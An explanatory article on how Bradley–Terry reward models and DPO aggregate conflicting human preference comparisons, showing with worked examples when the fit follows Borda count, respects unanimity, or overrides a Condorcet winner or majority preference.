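# When Bradley–Terry reward learning and DPO override unanimous and majority preferences

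## Learning one reward from many people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that use people's judgments of a language model's answers to shape its behavior after its initial training. In the usual version, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a numerical reward that accounts for their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses with high rewards. People often disagree, but the reward model gives each response only one reward, so it has to combine their conflicting preferences. Since 2020, researchers have studied how it does this using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. They have found that the standard training objective can give the higher reward to a response that every annotator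 likes less. It can also rank a response first even though another response would beat it in a majority vote.

### Comparisons and pooling

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and one annotator's choice between them. The annotator is usually a person, but can also be a written principle such as helpfulness or harmlessness. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter that compares responses by that principle alone. Some developers collect rankings and break them into pairs. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites labeling instructions under which a person ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs.

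Training then pools every annotator's choices into one dataset, and the training objective does not depend on who made which choice. For a fixed prompt, the only information it keeps about the annotators' opinions is, for each pair of responses a and b, the fraction of annotators who prefer a to b, written P(a ≻ b).

Suppose five annotators rank three responses, a, b and c. Three of them rank a ≻ b ≻ c, and the other two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Then P(a ≻ b) = 3/5, P(a ≻ c) = 3/5 and P(b ≻ c) = 1. With complete data, meaning that every annotator compares every pair, the dataset holds fifteen comparisons.

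Few public datasets include the individual annotators' labels behind such shares. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, and found that the crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual items. An attempt to repeat the analysis on HelpSteer2 failed because that dataset has only aggregated scores, with no annotator identities.

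### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model, named for a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that each response y has a reward r(y) and that a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Responses with equal rewards each have an even chance of winning. A response has a 73% chance if its reward is one point higher and a 95% chance if it is three points higher. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an objective based on this model as the most common one for training reward models.

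Fitting the model means choosing the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. The likelihood is the product, over all comparisons, of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum to minimize, in which each comparison contributes

log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))).

If the winner's reward is one point higher than the loser's, the comparison adds log(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.31, to the loss. It adds about 0.69 if the rewards are equal and about 1.31 if the winner's is one point lower. The loss is therefore lower when the reward orders a pair correctly, and it keeps falling, more and more slowly, as the gap widens.

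When annotators disagree, increasing r(a) − r(b) lowers some of these contributions and raises others. In the five-annotator example, let d = r(a) − r(b). The five comparisons of a with b contribute 3 log(1 + e^(−d)) + 2 log(1 + e^d). This total is 3.47 at d = 0 and rises to 4.63 at d = 2, because the two dissenting choices contribute much more. The minimum is 3.37, at d = log(3/2), or about 0.41, where σ(d) = 3/5. For a single contested pair, then, the model reproduces the share of annotators who chose a.

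Three responses are harder to fit because the reward gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Matching the 3/5 share for a over b and the 3/5 share for a over c would give b and c the same reward, so the model would predict an even split between them. But all five annotators prefer b to c. No rewards reproduce all three shares, so the fitted reward is a compromise among the fifteen comparisons, and which ones it fits poorly depends on the shape of the loss.

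The loss may also have no minimum at finite rewards. If the data contained only the unanimous preference for b over c, fitting would push their rewards apart without limit. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that a finite optimum exists exactly when, within each group of responses connected by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from any response to any other. The example meets this condition because b beats c five times, c beats a twice, and a beats b three times.

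### Estimating a quality or settling a disagreement

The same fitted reward can be interpreted in two ways. On the estimation reading, each response has one true quality, and annotators disagree because they perceive it with error. Pooling more people averages the error away. Noothigattu and colleagues trace this idea to Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that votes are noisy estimates of a correct ranking. On the aggregation reading, annotators disagree because they value different things. No correct reward underlies their choices, and the fitted reward is a collective decision.

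The estimation reading is harder to defend when the comparisons come from many people. The noise model behind Bradley–Terry describes a single decision maker whose perception varies, and Noothigattu and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that one such model captures a whole group. Their example is a study of kidney exchange in which online workers chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers pooled the answers, fitted one Bradley–Terry model, and used the resulting ranking of patient profiles to help a matching algorithm set priorities. The workers' disagreements over such a question are hard to see as mere errors.

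The evidence on ordinary model responses is more mixed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to text, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. On comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting evidently removed some noise, but the improvement was modest. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that pooling recovers a real signal when annotators understand the question alike, hold stable views and can express them through the interface, as is plausible when one response is clearly better. They doubt that these conditions hold for questions of value. Some answers may express no preference at all, which would also count against the aggregation reading.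 When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Pooled labels are not enough to tell which reading is correct. Suppose 60% of labels favor a over b in each of two large populations. In the divided population, 60% of people always choose a and the rest always choose b. In the noisy population, everyone chooses a with probability 0.6 on each occasion. Labels from two different people conflict 48% of the time in both populations. Only asking the same person twice distinguishes them, since repeated answers never conflict in the divided population but conflict 48% of the time in the noisy one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, in general, anonymous forced choices reveal a population's overall lean, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting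 or how many people had no strict preference and picked a side because they had to.

On the aggregation reading, there is no true reward to estimate, so a learned reward can't be judged by how close it comes to the truth. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for the axiomatic approach that Kenneth Arrow made prominent in the study of voting, which sets out properties that an acceptable rule should have and checks which rules have them. The axioms are somewhat useful on the estimation reading too, because they show what happens when the Bradley–Terry model is false. If the model were exactly true of the pooled population, P(a ≻ b) would exceed one half exactly when r(a) exceeded r(b), and the order of the true rewards could never contradict a majority.

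### Four axioms

The definitions below take each annotator to have a complete ranking of the responses, and the data to be complete.

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers a to b, then a receives the higher reward.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the annotators rank the same response first, that response receives the highest reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward class can express that ranking, the learned reward produces it.
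- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each other response, taken one at a time, it receives the highest reward.

In the five-annotator example, Pareto optimality requires only that b score above c. Three of the five annotators rank a first, and a is the Condorcet winner because it beats both b and c by three votes to two. The majority preferences on the three pairs form the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, so pairwise majority consistency requires that full order.

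The last two axioms are conditional because majorities do not always form a ranking. In the classical example given by Xiao and colleagues, a third of the annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, a third b ≻ c ≻ a, and a third c ≻ a ≻ b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. No reward can agree with all three majorities in this Condorcet cycle, because it would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement in such a case.

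Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency, since a response that more than half of the annotators rank first beats every other response. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) calls Condorcet consistency a weaker version of pairwise majority consistency. This holds when the majorities form a ranking, because the top response is then the Condorcet winner. It can fail when a Condorcet winner beats three other responses that form a cycle among themselves. Pairwise majority consistency then requires nothing, while Condorcet consistency still requires the winner to be ranked first. The paper also proves that a reward can satisfy both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency but fail Condorcet consistency. A majority ranking always respects unanimous preferences, so pairwise majority consistency guarantees Pareto optimality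 when such a ranking exists, but not otherwise. Pareto optimality implies none of the other three axioms.

The case for respecting unanimity is stronger than the case for respecting majorities. Every standard voting rule satisfies Pareto optimality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, concede that perfect unanimity is rare among people, but a rule that violates it overrides the strongest consensus the data could contain. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters most when the annotators are a handful of written principles, which can easily all agree. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that respecting a strong preference on one pair can mean overriding a narrow majority on another, and do not think such cases are pathological.

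Pareto optimality also requires complete data. Noothigattu and colleagues imagine a dataset in which a beats b a hundred times, b beats c once and c beats a once, with no other comparisons. Each recorded pair is unanimous, but respecting all of them would force the three rewards to be equal, even though a beat b a hundred times.

### Free scores, features and DPO

So far, the fit could choose any reward. A free-score reward (also called tabular or unrestricted) gives each response an independent number. It is convenient for analysis but useless in deployment, because it cannot predict a score for a response that nobody has compared. A working reward model is feature-based. It computes the reward from a vector of features φ(y), using a function whose parameters all responses share, so changing one response's score generally changes others.

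The simplest feature-based reward is the linear function r(y) = θ·φ(y), where the features φ are fixed and the parameters θ are learned. It corresponds to training only a final layer on top of a pretrained language model's internal representation of a response. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the representation as well, so the linear reward is best treated as a tractable special case.

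Sharing parameters can limit the rankings a reward can express. Nasipuri and colleagues place three responses on a line, with single features 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward either rises or falls along the line, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle response first. If a were the middle response in the five-annotator example, no θ would yield a ≻ b ≻ c. This is why the definition of pairwise majority consistency exempts rankings outside the reward class. With two features, the three responses need not lie on one line. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that when they don't, a linear reward can produce any reward gaps between them, and so behaves just like a free-score reward.

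*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPO, which trains the language model π directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss but replaces r(y) with an implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where the reference policy π_ref is the model from which training starts and β sets how strongly π stays tied to it. This implicit reward is still one number per response, so DPO also settles the annotators' disagreements on a single scale.

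An axiom can therefore fail because of the aggregation rule or because the reward class is restricted. Even when every response has its own score and the data are complete, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a classical voting method that respects unanimity but can overrule majorities. With a linear reward, the same loss can reverse even a unanimous preference, as Ge and colleagues showed. One can distinguish the two causes by giving every response its own score, keeping the data and loss unchanged, and checking whether the failure remains.

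## Separate scores for each response: unanimity and the Borda ranking

A response's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other responses in the comparison set. With free scores and complete data, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score. In the five-annotator example, the Borda scores of a, b and c are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Giving each response a point every time an annotator ranks it above another response produces the same order, with seven points for b, six for a and two for c. So b gets the highest reward, even though a is the Condorcet winner.

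### Recorded wins equal predicted wins

Suppose N annotators compare m responses, and write n(a ≻ x) for the number who prefer a to x. The part of the loss that depends on r(a) is a sum over the other responses x:

Σₓ [n(a ≻ x) log(1 + e^(r(x) − r(a))) + n(x ≻ a) log(1 + e^(r(a) − r(x)))].

The derivative of log(1 + e^t) is σ(t), and σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Since n(a ≻ x) and n(x ≻ a) add up to N, the derivative of the sum with respect to r(a) simplifies to

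Σₓ [N σ(r(a) − r(x)) − n(a ≻ x)].

At the minimum this is zero, so

Σₓ n(a ≻ x) = N Σₓ σ(r(a) − r(x)).

The left side is the number of comparisons that a won, and the right side is the number that the fitted model predicts it would win. The same equation holds for every response.

Solving these equations numerically for the five-annotator example gives r(b) − r(a) ≈ 0.31 and r(a) − r(c) ≈ 1.24.

| Response | Recorded wins | Predicted wins |
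|---|---|---|
| a | 3 over b + 3 over c = 6 | 2.12 + 3.88 = 6 |
| b | 2 over a + 5 over c = 7 | 2.88 + 4.12 = 7 |
| c | 2 over a + 0 over b = 2 | 1.12 + 0.88 = 2 |

The model gets every individual pair somewhat wrong, but the errors cancel within each row.

It remains to show that more wins mean a higher reward. The equation for a leaves out a itself and the equation for b leaves out b, so the two sums are not quite comparable. Adding an imaginary comparison of each response with itself, which counts as half a win because σ(0) = 1/2, removes the difference. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(x)) over all m responses. Then, for every response y,

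f(r(y)) = (wins of y)/N + 1/2.

The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So r(a) > r(b) exactly when a has more wins than b. All responses take part in the same number of comparisons, so ranking them by wins gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

### From chess tournaments to hidden context

This mathematics began with chess tournaments. Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001, translated from a 1929 German paper) starts from tournaments in which every pair of players meets equally often and players are ranked by games won. Zermelo wanted a method that also worked when some pairs met more often than others, and arrived at the model that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered. Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* describes Zermelo's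 procedure for fitting the model, which repeatedly adjusts the players' strengths until they stop changing. Each player's predicted number of wins then equals the recorded number.

*Fraction-like ratings from preferential voting* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) reports that Zermelo also proved that, with complete data and a finite solution, the fitted strengths order the players exactly as their average shares of wins do. It traces the underlying count to Nikolaus von Kues, who proposed it in 1433, more than three centuries before Jean-Charles de Borda. Halpern and colleagues give a slightly different history. They credit Zermelo with the equation between recorded and predicted wins, and cite *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) for the form closest to the current theorem. They also note that Zermelo and several later writers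 assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model. Dropping this assumption matters when annotators disagree about values. The derivation above uses only the counts, so it describes how the fit treats a disagreement whatever its cause.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the theorem to RLHF. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, or a momentary error of judgment. They prove that the free-score reward ranks responses by Borda score if the compared pairs are chosen uniformly at random and the hidden context has the same distribution for every pair.

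Their leading example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Leaving out the grant information helps these users slightly but greatly hurts the low-income minority. The comparisons record only which answer each user preferred, so the learned reward is higher for answers that leave it out. A reward fitted to numerical ratings of each answer's benefit would instead approach the average benefit, which is higher for answers that include it.

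Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem on artificial data. Each response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values a response at its number. From 0.8 upward, half the annotators value a response at twice its number and the other half at zero, so the average value still equals the number. A response just below 0.8 has a Borda score of about 0.9, while the response at 1, which has the highest average value, scores only 0.55 because half the annotators place it at the bottom. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

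Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the five-annotator example, three people rank a first, but b receives the highest reward. If two of the three falsely report a ≻ c ≻ b, then b drops from seven wins to five, and a comes first with six.

### Why a unanimous preference survives

Pareto optimality follows from the Borda ranking. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b, and take any third response x. An annotator who ranks b above x also ranks a above x, so a beats x at least as often as b does. a also beats b in all N of their direct comparisons. Hence a has at least N more wins than b in total, and r(a) > r(b).

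The argument also gives a lower bound on the gap. Since a leads by at least N wins, f(r(a)) exceeds f(r(b)) by at least 1. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the slope of f is at most m/4, and the gap r(a) − r(b) must be at least 4/m. For three responses this bound is 1.33. In the five-annotator example, where everyone prefers b to c, the actual gap is 1.55. The bound shrinks as the comparison set grows, so among a hundred responses a unanimous preference guarantees a gap of only 0.04.

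All this assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards. With complete data, this fails only when the responses split into two groups and every annotator prefers every response in the upper group to every response in the lower one. Camps and colleagues show that, as the loss approaches its lower limit in such cases, the gap between the groups grows without bound in the direction the annotators agree on. Within a group that cannot be split again in the same way, the gaps settle at values determined by the group's own comparisons. Members of such a group have identical records against every response outside it, so the order of the rewards is still the Borda order.

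A penalty on large rewards avoids the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues add (λ/2) Σ r(x)² to the loss, with λ > 0, which guarantees a unique minimum. Newman suggests a penalty equivalent to giving each competitor two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Either penalty adds an increasing function of the response's own reward to f. The new f is still increasing and the same for every response, so the Borda order and the unanimity guarantee still hold, although recorded and predicted wins now agree only approximately.

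### What the guarantee needs

Recorded wins equal predicted wins in any dataset with a finite unpenalized fit, however uneven. If T(a, x) is the number of comparisons between a and x, the equation for a becomes

Σₓ n(a ≻ x) = Σₓ T(a, x) σ(r(a) − r(x)).

But the terms' weights now differ from one response to another, so a single function f no longer applies to all responses, and the rewards need not follow the order by share of wins. Camps and colleagues observe that the agreement "easily disappears" when data are incomplete.

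In sport this is often an advantage. *Tournament design* (2024) discusses the leagues that stopped early because of COVID-19. Ranking teams by total points would have been unfair because some had faced stronger opponents than others, so researchers proposed rankings that corrected for this. One proposal uses a paired-comparison model to predict the missing matches. A Bradley–Terry fit likewise gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, but it doesn't correct for who judged each comparison. The annotators who compared a with c may have different values from those who compared b with c, and pooling their judgments removes any record of that difference.

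Noothigattu and colleagues therefore state their Pareto condition in terms of the pooled counts. It applies to a and b if:

- a beats b more often than b beats a;
- for every third response x, a beats x more often than b does;
- for every third response x, a loses to x less often than b does.

They prove that under these conditions every best fit has r(a) ≥ r(b). The proof is by contradiction. If a best fit had r(a) < r(b), swapping the two rewards would make the comparisons between a and b more probable, because a won most of them. It would also make the comparisons with each x more probable, because the larger reward would now belong to the response with more wins and fewer losses against x. The swapped rewards would therefore fit better, so the original rewards could not have been a best fit. The theorem holds for any model in which the chance of winning is a strictly increasing function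 of the reward gap, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution in place of σ.

These conditions are so demanding that even the unanimous preference for b over c in the five-annotator example doesn't meet them, because b and c both beat a exactly twice and the inequalities are strict. The swapping argument still works when the counts against third responses are equal, so the stated conditions are stricter than the proof needs. In their *Author Response* to reviewers, Noothigattu and colleagues defend the restriction on third responses as appropriate for their setting, where each annotator contributes their own dataset. If every annotator prefers a to b, and each compares a with x as often as b with x, the pooled counts will very probably satisfy the conditions once the datasets are large.

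Their other positive result is monotonicity. Adding a comparison in which a beats b never lowers a's reward relative to any other response, and never raises b's. They regard this as their main result. The proof is much harder than the swap argument because one new comparison can change every reward at once.

The fit can violate both pairwise majority consistency and separability, which requires that an order on which two datasets agree should survive when they are merged. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats c by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. The first also contains 101 comparisons between b and c, of which c wins 100. The second contains 101 comparisons between a and b, of which b wins 100. Fitted separately, each dataset puts a above c by log(6/4), or about 0.41. Merged, they put c above a by about 3.9, because the lopsided results now form a chain from c through b to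 a. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behavior "perfectly sensible", which it is if the comparisons are noisy readings of one scale. For three responses with equally many comparisons on each pair, they found such reversals in about 1.5% of random pairs of datasets under the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

### An uneven division of labor

The same kind of chain can overturn a unanimous preference. Suppose there are two camps of annotators. The c-camp ranks c ≻ a ≻ b and the a-camp ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, so everyone prefers a to b, but the camps do not label the same pairs.

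| Pair | Labels from the c-camp | Labels from the a-camp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | one label, from either camp | | a wins 1–0 |
| a and c | 9 | 1 | c wins 9–1 |
| b and c | 1 | 9 | b wins 9–1 |

Set r(c) = 0. Response a has two wins in total and b has nine, so the equations are

10σ(r(a)) + σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 2,

10σ(r(b)) + σ(r(b) − r(a)) = 9.

Adding them gives σ(r(a)) + σ(r(b)) = 1, so r(b) = −r(a). Substituting this into the first equation gives 10σ(r(a)) + σ(2r(a)) = 2, so r(a) ≈ −1.42 and r(b) − r(a) ≈ 2.84. The model therefore predicts that b beats a with probability 94.5%, although no annotator prefers b.

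The order of a and b reverses because of which annotators labeled which pairs. Annotators who rank c first made most of the comparisons between a and c, while annotators who rank c last made most of those between b and c. The reward class is not the cause, since each response has a free score. If the two camps were equally large and everyone labeled every pair, the same loss would put a above b by about 1.51. The example does not contradict the theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues, because a beats c once and b beats c nine times.

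More direct comparisons between a and b would help. With none, b would lead by 4.39, so the single recorded comparison already reduces the gap considerably. With eight wins for a, the two would tie, and a ninth would put a ahead. With ten comparisons on every pair, a leads by about 0.27.

However, comparing every pair equally often does not solve the problem in general. Suppose there is a fourth response d, which each camp ranks next to c, and the camps divide the labels on d as they do those on c. With ten comparisons per pair, a beats b ten times and beats c and d once each, so it has twelve wins. Response b beats c and d nine times each, so it has eighteen. Because every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fit ranks the responses by total wins and again places b above a.

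The problem disappears if the mix of annotators who compare a with x matches the mix who compare b with x. Complete data make the two mixes match exactly, and assigning annotators to pairs at random makes them match on average, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues can derive the Borda ranking without every annotator labelling every pair. Some responses can appear more often than others, provided that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently. Halpern and colleagues prove the Borda theorem for that case, weighting each opponent by how often it appears, and the argument for unanimity also holds.

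Some datasets depart from this by design. HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of comparisons between chatbot responses, has one half labeled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Treated as annotators, the two criteria label different pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model gave the harmful answer the higher reward on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. They attribute the combined figure to Borda-style aggregation of the two criteria. That is plausible, but the theorem does not strictly apply to a language model trained on such a split, and many other ways of mixing the criteria would also give an intermediate figure. The experiment also does not test unanimity,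 because the criteria conflict on these prompts.

Pooled data do not reveal a reversal like the one between a and b. The 21 comparisons in the three-response example could also have come from a population in which 90% of people hold b ≻ c ≻ a and 10% hold a ≻ c ≻ b. If people were drawn at random from that population, we would expect them to favor c over a by 9 to 1 and b over c by 9 to 1, and the one comparison between a and b would have happened to go to someone in the minority. There, 90% of people want b ranked first. A rule that uses only the pooled counts must give this population the same ranking as the one in the example.

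## How a Condorcet winner loses

With complete data and free scores, the Bradley–Terry fit never reverses a unanimous preference. It can still reverse a majority preference, even when more than half of the annotators share a first choice, which therefore beats every other response head to head. The five-annotator example is the smallest such case with three responses.

### The five annotators in full

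Three of the five annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c and the other two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Because b has seven pairwise wins to a's six, the fit scores b about 0.305 above a. The model predicts that b beats a 57.6% of the time, but the observed rate is 40%. Ranking b above a violates majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Free scores can express the majority order a ≻ b ≻ c, but the fitted order is b ≻ a ≻ c.

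The error comes from the comparisons with c. Suppose that a and b had equal rewards. The best-fitting reward for c would then be log 4 lower, and the model would predict that a and b each beat c four times out of five and split their five comparisons with each other evenly. In fact, a wins three times against b, half a win more than predicted, and three times against c, one win fewer than predicted. b wins half a comparison fewer than predicted against a and one more against c. Fitting the direct vote therefore favors a higher reward for a than for b, but fitting the comparisons with c favors the reverse, and this effect is twice as strong.

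The total loss is 8.39 at the fitted rewards and 8.47 when a and b are tied, which is the lowest loss possible without placing b above a. Placing b above a against the majority's preference thus reduces the loss by less than 1%. Nobody ranks c first, but without it in the comparison set, a would lead b.

With more responses like c, the fit can contradict larger majorities. Suppose a share p of the annotators rank a first and b second, while the rest rank b first and a last. With m responses, a's win shares add up to (m − 1)p and b's add up to m − 1 − p, so b gets a higher reward than a whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. This threshold is two thirds with three responses and 90% with ten, so with ten responses b could receive the highest reward even though 89 of 100 annotators rank a first.

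The fit may not rank a Condorcet winner first, but it can never rank it last. A Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda score is above one half. The average score over all responses is exactly one half, so at least one response must score lower than the winner.

Further training can turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in behavior. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five rankings to prove that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent. As the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks to zero, the policy that maximizes the learned reward always answers with b. A modest penalty does not help much. With a penalty weight of 0.1 in the standard objective, training multiplies the odds of b over a by exp(0.305/0.1), or about 21, relative to the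 reference policy.

### Condorcet cycles

The failure in the five-annotator example is different from the problem of Condorcet cycles, where no reward can agree with every majority. Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures the majorities if r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of the annotators prefer y to y′. This definition constrains only the order of the rewards, not how reward gaps relate to win shares. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

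A cycle of any length rules out such a reward, not only the classical three-way cycle. If the majorities contain no cycle, they form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down that ranking give such a reward. It is enough to check triples for cycles, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. In a cycle of four or more responses, take any three in a row, where the first beats the second and the second beats the third. If the third beats the first, the three form a cycle. Otherwise the first beats the third, and leaving out the second gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

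The majority preferences in the five-annotator example do not form a cycle. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c match all three majorities, but the fitting rule produces rewards that do not.

The Bradley–Terry fit can also rank a Condorcet winner first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one response beats three others with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, while those three beat one another in a cycle. No reward can capture all these majorities, but the Condorcet winner's shares total 1.56, against 1.44, 1.48 and 1.52 for the others, so the fit ranks it first. In the classical three-way cycle, every response has a Borda score of one half, so the fit gives all three the same reward, which seems reasonable for a symmetrical disagreement.

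How often cycles arise depends on the assumed population. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also studied the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. Each annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those left with probability proportional to its weight. With at least three annotators and weights within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls to zero more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses when there are three annotators.

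These theorems are weaker evidence about divided populations than they may seem. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the two responses' weights. This is a Bradley–Terry model with rewards log λ and log λ′, so the underlying preferences contain no cycle. The cycles arise because a few annotators rank many responses, some of them nearly equal, which makes the recorded majorities noisy. If the responses were held fixed and had distinct weights, adding annotators would make the cycles disappear. Adding annotators would not change the result in the five-annotator example, because copying each annotator a thousand times leaves every share and fitted reward the same.

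### When the fit follows the majorities

If the Bradley–Terry model is true of the pooled data, the fit recovers its true rewards and so agrees with every majority.

The Bradley–Terry model has to hold for the pooled choices, not just for each annotator separately. If each of the five annotators chose according to their own Bradley–Terry model with widely spaced rewards, each would almost always follow one ranking. With wide enough spacing, the pooled shares would come as close as we like to those in the example.

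A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, also suffices. It requires that if at least half of the annotators prefer a to b and at least half prefer b to c, then the share who prefer a to c is at least as large as the larger of those two shares. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that this is equivalent to another common definition, which requires that the responses can be ordered so that a higher one does at least as well as a lower one against any given response.

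This makes the fit follow the majorities. To prove it, suppose a majority prefers a to b, and let x be any third response.

- If at least half prefer b to x, the condition directly gives P(a ≻ x) ≥ P(b ≻ x).
- If a majority prefers x to b but at least half prefer a to x, the same inequality is obvious.
- If a majority prefers x to both, then x beats a and a beats b, so the condition gives P(x ≻ b) ≥ P(x ≻ a). This is the same inequality again.

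So a does at least as well as b against every third response and beats b directly. It has the higher Borda score and, with complete data and free scores, the higher reward. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes the corresponding point that the order of average win shares matches the underlying order throughout this class of models.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker assumption than Bradley–Terry. If 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, a Bradley–Terry model must predict that about 69% prefer a to c. Strong stochastic transitivity allows any share from 60% upward. If 90% prefer a to c, for instance, the Bradley–Terry model is false, but fitting it still ranks the responses correctly.

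*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) compares strong stochastic transitivity with two weaker conditions. When majorities prefer a to b and b to c, moderate stochastic transitivity requires the share preferring a to c to be at least the smaller of those two majorities, while weak stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least one half. In the five-annotator example, 60% prefer a to b and 100% prefer b to c, so the strong condition would require everyone to prefer a to c. Only 60% do, which is just enough for the moderate condition, so moderate stochastic transitivity does not prevent a Condorcet winner from losing. Without ties, the weak condition is equivalent to the majority preferences having no cycles. It guarantees that a reward matching those preferences exists, but not that the fit will find it.

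Strong stochastic transitivity is sufficient but not necessary for the Condorcet winner to come first. If 70% of annotators held a ≻ b ≻ c and 30% held b ≻ c ≻ a, the condition would fail, but a would still come first, with a total of 1.4 against 1.3 for b. The condition is plausible when annotators perceive one common quality with error, since a better response should then do better against every opponent. It is much less plausible when a divides people and b does not, because a can then beat every opponent narrowly while b beats some of the same opponents almost unanimously.

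### Broad acceptability and near-duplicates

People disagree about whether the fit should have chosen a. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly opposes over a response with narrower majority support. In the example, b is such a compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two annotators rank a last. The average position of b is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for a. Someone who wants a chatbot to avoid answers that 40% of its users like least could reasonably prefer b. The standard objection, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that the same tendency favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

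Rankings alone cannot settle the dispute because they omit how strongly people feel. Suppose each annotator values each response on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare two sets of values that produce the same five rankings.

| | Three annotators value a, b, c at | Two annotators value a, b, c at | Average for a | Average for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b is a good compromise | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
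| b is a poor compromise | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Borda count in effect measures how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another by how many responses the annotator ranks between them. Two annotators place c between b and a, while the other three place nothing between a and b, so the minority's preference counts as stronger. This is sensible if the comparison set is a fair sample of possible answers, but much less so when a language model generates the set, because the model may produce many versions of the same answer.

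The five rankings could easily have arisen this way. Every annotator places c immediately below b, as we would expect if c were a slightly clumsier paraphrase of b. In that case, there are only two distinct answers, and 60% of annotators prefer a. Response b wins because the comparison includes a worse copy of it, so its win is little evidence of broad appeal.

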